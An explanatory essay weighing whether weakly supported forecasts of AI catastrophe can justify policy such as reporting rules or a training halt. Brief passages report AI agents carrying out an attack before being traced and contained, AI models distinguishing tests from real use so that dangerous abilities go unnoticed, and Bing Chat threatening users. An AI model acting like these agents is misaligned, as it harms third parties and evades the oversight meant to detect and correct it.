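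People noticed the attack and responded, as those who expect society to correct such failures would predict. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. But OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done, and a more capable system might do much more in that time.

### From short questions to extinction

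As the incident suggests, one way to make the record more useful is to forecast harms small enough to happen and be counted. The AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook do this, and they also estimate the chance of far larger disasters. If they give a 30% chance to each of many observable harms, people can check within a few years whether about 30% of them occurred. Automated forecasters can also answer far more questions than a human panel, though they may share errors, as Kauk's language models may have done.

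A good record of forecasting smaller harms still wouldn't settle who is right about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major AI risks, superforecasters and experts differed about tenfold on existential risk but gave similar answers about a much smaller disaster. Both groups expect that disaster, so scoring their forecasts of it can't show which group is right about existential risk.

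One group of superforecasters in the tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%, and raised it to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. This suggests that, by their own reasoning, underestimating AI progress made their risk estimates too low. But 1% is only a third of the experts' 3%. Faster progress in AI therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, because the rest of it concerns what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, which test scores don't measure.

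Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about politics that close within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question stayed open for 214 days in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters. They also cite a study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some slow-moving political questions, though much less accurately than over two years. Nobody knows how much skill remains over 75 years, or on an event without an agreed base rate.

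Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 independent events, another gives 0.38%, and none of the events happens. The first forecaster's estimates implied about a 5% chance of that outcome and the second's about 68%, so the result favours the second by 14 to 1. Forecasters can run a test like this on many kinds of rare event, but not on human extinction, which can happen only once.

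If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI, that will provide little evidence about which group in the adversarial collaboration had the better forecast. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.25 in the sceptics' favour, or about a third of a bit.

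## Can a weakly supported forecast justify policy?

Even if a government accepts a forecast of catastrophe, its response should depend on what the available measures cost and how much they would help. A town on a river should buy a $700,000 barrier that would prevent $10 million of flood damage if the chance of a flood is above 7%, which is the barrier's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A better forecast can show whether the chance is above that threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold.

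AI policy has thresholds too, but they are harder to calculate. Suppose a government values the damage from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion and is considering two measures. The first would require developers to report their most powerful systems, and any accidents with them, to a regulator. The second would halt the training of larger systems for several years. The figures in the table are invented.

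| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $100 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Halt | $1 trillion | 50% | 2% |

Each threshold is the measure's cost divided by the damage it would prevent if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. Forecasters who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 20% should agree about the reporting rule but disagree about the halt, while those at 5% and 50% should agree about both.

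Most figures that reach the public are above both thresholds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, Elon Musk's roughly 20%, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, perhaps governments shouldn't use these numbers at all.

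### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two Princeton researchers make that case. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. An estimate from past cases needs a class of similar events, and nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened.
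3. An estimate from theory needs a reliable model of how the event would come about, and nobody has one.
4. Any other estimate is a forecaster's personal judgment, which others could trust only if she had a good record on such questions, and nobody has one.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates.

The first premise comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly. The companies and people who would lose from the ban could fairly ask why a speculative danger justifies their sacrifice.

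They contrast AI with car accidents and asteroids. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to set a price. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the relation between size and frequency follows from physics. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, which no comparable theory covers.

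Personal judgments of extinction risk from AI vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines, with no quantitative models.

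Their objection is narrower than their essay's title might suggest. They largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. They don't object to forecasts of AI catastrophe as academic work, or to companies and other private decision makers using them. They also think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on those. When they reissued the essay more than two years later, they added that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan has been advising a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

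They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject policies that seem compelling only if the danger is urgent, above all restrictions on AI development.

### How well the premises hold up

It is reasonable to demand justification for restricting AI development, but allowing it needs justification too. A person who doesn't work in AI could fairly ask why her government let a company expose her to a risk that many experts put above 1%. Telling her that the estimates are unreliable wouldn't answer her question, because she could reject the belief that the risk is negligible for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. That may be a fair rule for deciding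 when the state can use force, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are too high on balance.

The premise about past cases is a better reason to give a wide range of estimates than to give none. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI differs from other events only in degree. The degree matters, since fallback estimates from different classes ranged from about 1% to 93%, but a forecaster can still openly divide her confidence among the classes.

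Critics are mostly right that these forecasts lack support from theory. Carlsmith's chain of premises shows that anyone who accepts his six conditional probabilities must accept about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, but no theory supplies those probabilities. A model of this kind can reveal inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but it can't show which consistent set of beliefs is true.

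The premise about track records rests partly on a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

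That conclusion depends on testing the forecasters mostly on ordinary events, on which they give identical forecasts. A test made up only of rare events would separate them much faster, as with the forecasters at 3% and 0.38%. If 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and exactly one happens, the result favours the first forecaster by more than 800 to 1. Such a test would be hard to assemble, though, and a forecaster who did well on factory explosions might do badly on AI.

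Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high answers. They say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. As they acknowledge in a note, the rule actually rewards reporting the average of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the average is about 1%. That is about half the higher figure and 100 times the lower one, but it is also the probability she ought to hold.

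Their other reasons for suspecting inflation are more persuasive. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk seem more likely to take up forecasting. Both are reasons to lower a survey's figure somewhat, but neither shows by how much.

### Does refusing a number avoid an estimate?

A government that rejects both measures in the table because it distrusts every forecast acts the same way as one that is sure the risk is below 0.01%. Even so, its officials might think the risk is 3% but refuse to restrict anyone on such poor evidence, just as jurors may acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty. Those officials are accepting a 3% risk for the sake of a principle, and should say so, because people who agree with them about the evidence may think the principle isn't worth the risk.

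Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this difficulty when they recommend measures that would help at any level of risk. It is harder to avoid when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the probabilities of catastrophe with and without restrictions, and no reference class, theory or tested record supports either one. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty should make Narayanan and Kapoor less sure of this claim too, and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

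Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers when they assess other people's views. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would put the limit near 0.015%. They were disputing her use of the word "optimist", not estimating the risk, but their reply shows how hard it is to discuss AI risk without some idea of which probabilities are large.

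Another reader raised a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, but they can't tell from a single probability of doom which precautions the forecaster assumed. If everyone expects governments to impose strict controls, the forecast may be low because of those controls, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason to drop the controls.

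### Evidence that courts and science exclude

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she has some sympathy for their position. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which makes jurors ignore rumours about where the defendant was even though a rumour can be evidence. Cotra argues that scientists likewise refuse to count many observations and arguments that should change a careful person's mind, so they reach the truth much more slowly than the most perceptive individuals. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus.

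Cotra defends these strict standards anyway. People will never agree on their priors, but they can agree on a fact when the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior. Rules such as peer review and replication work even when some participants are biased, and nobody has to judge who is honest. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence, Cotra would expect bans on vaccines sooner than well-designed AI rules. She admits this is a guess, but a government can't easily accept speculative arguments from thoughtful people and reject them from everyone else.

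She worries that AI changes faster than scientists can study it. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. As a result, METR couldn't measure how much the tools had improved.

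A long delay is riskier when the danger may arrive before researchers agree about it. Cotra still hopes that they can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time, partly because each new system gives them more to test. She doesn't say how likely such agreement is.

Her distinction allows someone to hold a forecast of 10% and still oppose a law that rests on it. The forecast should use every argument, including those a court would refuse to hear, but the law has to work even when used by people with worse judgment and other motives. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, seems less open to this separation. It rejects the idea that governments can put "speculative" risks in a category of their own and give them low priority.

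### Matching confidence to the stakes

A government could ask how confident its experts are in a probability, rather than accept or reject it outright. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applies this idea to earthquakes, building on work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Experts rate their confidence separately from the probability, in words such as "low" and "high". New data can therefore raise their confidence without changing the estimate, just as tossing a coin many times can leave the estimated chance of heads at 50% but make it less likely to shift with further tosses.

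In Hill's version, an expert gives a series of ranges, each inside the next. She might have low confidence that a probability is close to 1%, but high confidence that it is no more than 5%. When more is at stake in a decision, she needs more confidence, so she has to consider a wider range.

The ranges can have gaps in the middle. Eleven models of earthquakes in Italy gave a weighted average of about 5.7 earthquakes of a certain size a year. The two models that the experts rated highest gave 4.75 and 6.1. An expert who thinks one of these two is right, but can't tell which, may have little confidence in a rate halfway between them. Opinion about AI has a similar gap. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%, and a figure in the middle would represent neither side's view.

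Suppose an adviser to the government in the earlier example holds the ranges below. Each entry gives a measure's benefit minus its cost, from the bottom of the range to the top.

| Confidence | Range for the risk | Reporting rule | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% to 6% | $40 to $60 billion | $1 to $2 trillion |
| Medium | 1% to 15% | $10 to $150 billion | −$0.5 to $6.5 trillion |
| High | 0.1% to 30% | $0.9 to $300 billion | −$0.95 to $14 trillion |

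The reporting rule is worth its cost everywhere in the table, so the government can adopt it without deciding how much confidence it needs. The halt is worth its cost throughout the narrow range but not throughout the wider ones. Since a trillion dollars and possibly a catastrophe are at stake, the government should presumably use the widest range, which doesn't settle whether to impose the halt.

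A government that acts only when a measure's benefits exceed its costs at every probability in the range will reject the halt. Zanetti also mentions the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. At a risk of 30%, the expected loss is $30 trillion if the government does nothing and $16 trillion with the halt, including the cost of the halt, so this rule favours the halt. Requiring more confidence can therefore lead to either answer, depending on whether the government is more cautious about restrictions or about disasters.

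The effect of the halt is uncertain too. Suppose it could halve the risk or raise it by a fifth, for example by moving development to less careful countries. Its worst expected result is then a loss of $37 trillion, and the decision rule that favoured the halt now favours the reporting rule alone. If Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that restrictions would backfire, that evidence is a stronger argument against a halt than the unreliability of the forecasts.

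### Is a 1% forecast a Pascal's mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people's concern about AI resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Philosophers discuss a version without infinities called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he can, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, so it seems that you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, he can threaten more people.

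Most people think paying would be a mistake, though they disagree about why. One reason is that the threat should become less believable as the stranger names larger numbers. Another is that refusing might save just as many people for some equally bizarre reason, and you have no evidence about which is more likely. Paying would also encourage others to invent threats.

A forecast of 1% or 10% is very different from one in a trillion. Homeowners sensibly insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. We can also test whether a decision depends on the probability. The halt in the example is worthwhile at 10% but would not be if the forecast were a thousand times lower, so evidence about the probability can change the decision. In a Pascal's mugging, the threat is so large that such evidence makes no difference.

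Placing a very large value on the loss can turn the same decision into a Pascal's mugging. Some people include in the loss everyone who might ever live if humanity survives. If the government did so and valued the loss at a billion times $100 trillion, the halt would be worthwhile at any risk above two in a hundred billion, and no realistic evidence could bring a forecast below that. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust policies that need such numbers. They also object that a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures, but that disagreement is about whether 1% is a good estimate.

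A forecast that isn't tiny can still lead to a Pascal's mugging in other ways. If a forecaster gives at least 1% to every disaster she can't rule out, anyone can get 1% from her by describing a new disaster. The probability that matters for a decision may also be much smaller than the forecast. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and a measure has one chance in a billion of preventing it, the argument for the measure depends on that tiny probability.

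*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats AI as a credible danger if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, because humanity might well survive. If such technology had a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.1%, which would justify the reporting rule in the example but not the halt. The essay recommends only urgent research and precautions, without specifying their exact form.

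### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to decide whether to act before they have good evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The report, which had input from more than 100 experts, doesn't recommend either course. Kapoor was among its writers and Narayanan was among its senior advisers.

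The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to loss of control over AI, whose probability it described as "particularly contested". If the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical and political work in advance. If it isn't, much of that work will be wasted. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which leaves a government in much the same position.

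The value of waiting depends on what the government would learn. Suppose its forecast is 5%, and it expects two years of research to either lower this to 1% (a 75% chance) or raise it to 17% (a 25% chance). Imposing the halt now has an expected net benefit of $1.5 trillion. If the government waits, it will impose the halt only if the forecast rises, for an expected net benefit of about $1.9 trillion. Waiting is better if nothing gets worse in the meantime. But if a later halt would remove less than about 41% of the risk instead of 50%, acting now is better.

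A forecast's resilience, or how well it would hold up to new evidence, matters here even to someone who otherwise looks only at expected values. If more research were unlikely to change the 5% estimate, the government would gain little by waiting. Weak support for a forecast is a reason to delay an expensive measure only when better evidence is likely to arrive soon and waiting is fairly safe.

Better evidence may not become available without intervention. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies keep much of what they know about their systems private, and outsiders can't afford to repeat training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

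### Rules that produce evidence

Many people respond to this dilemma by asking for stricter standards of proof. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, he said that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, argued in 2024 that a danger should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require heavy commitments. This argument is strong when a measure is expensive and hard to reverse. A standard of evidence also gives opponents something to check and makes it harder to shape the law by telling the most frightening story.

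Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the flight that destroyed it. The rule used earlier for coins would still have given a 9% chance of failure on the tenth flight, so nine successes were much weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed.

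Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a high standard of proof. It doesn't show that the standard is wrong for AI, since people can demand evidence of a danger that turns out not to exist.

The paper's most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of the most powerful systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies have a reason not to keep such records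 voluntarily, since lawyers warn them that a written note about a danger can cause them to lose a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues concede that process rules burden developers and could lead to stricter laws later. They answer that stricter laws would follow only if policymakers found the resulting information persuasive. This seems a little optimistic, because a regulator with new powers may extend them for other reasons. Their comparison is also easiest to make for registration, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. An independent assessment that delayed every release by months would need a stronger justification.

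Even so, this proposal is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since accident reports would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In the example, the reporting rule is worthwhile at both the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Only the halt requires the government to decide which group is closer to the truth.
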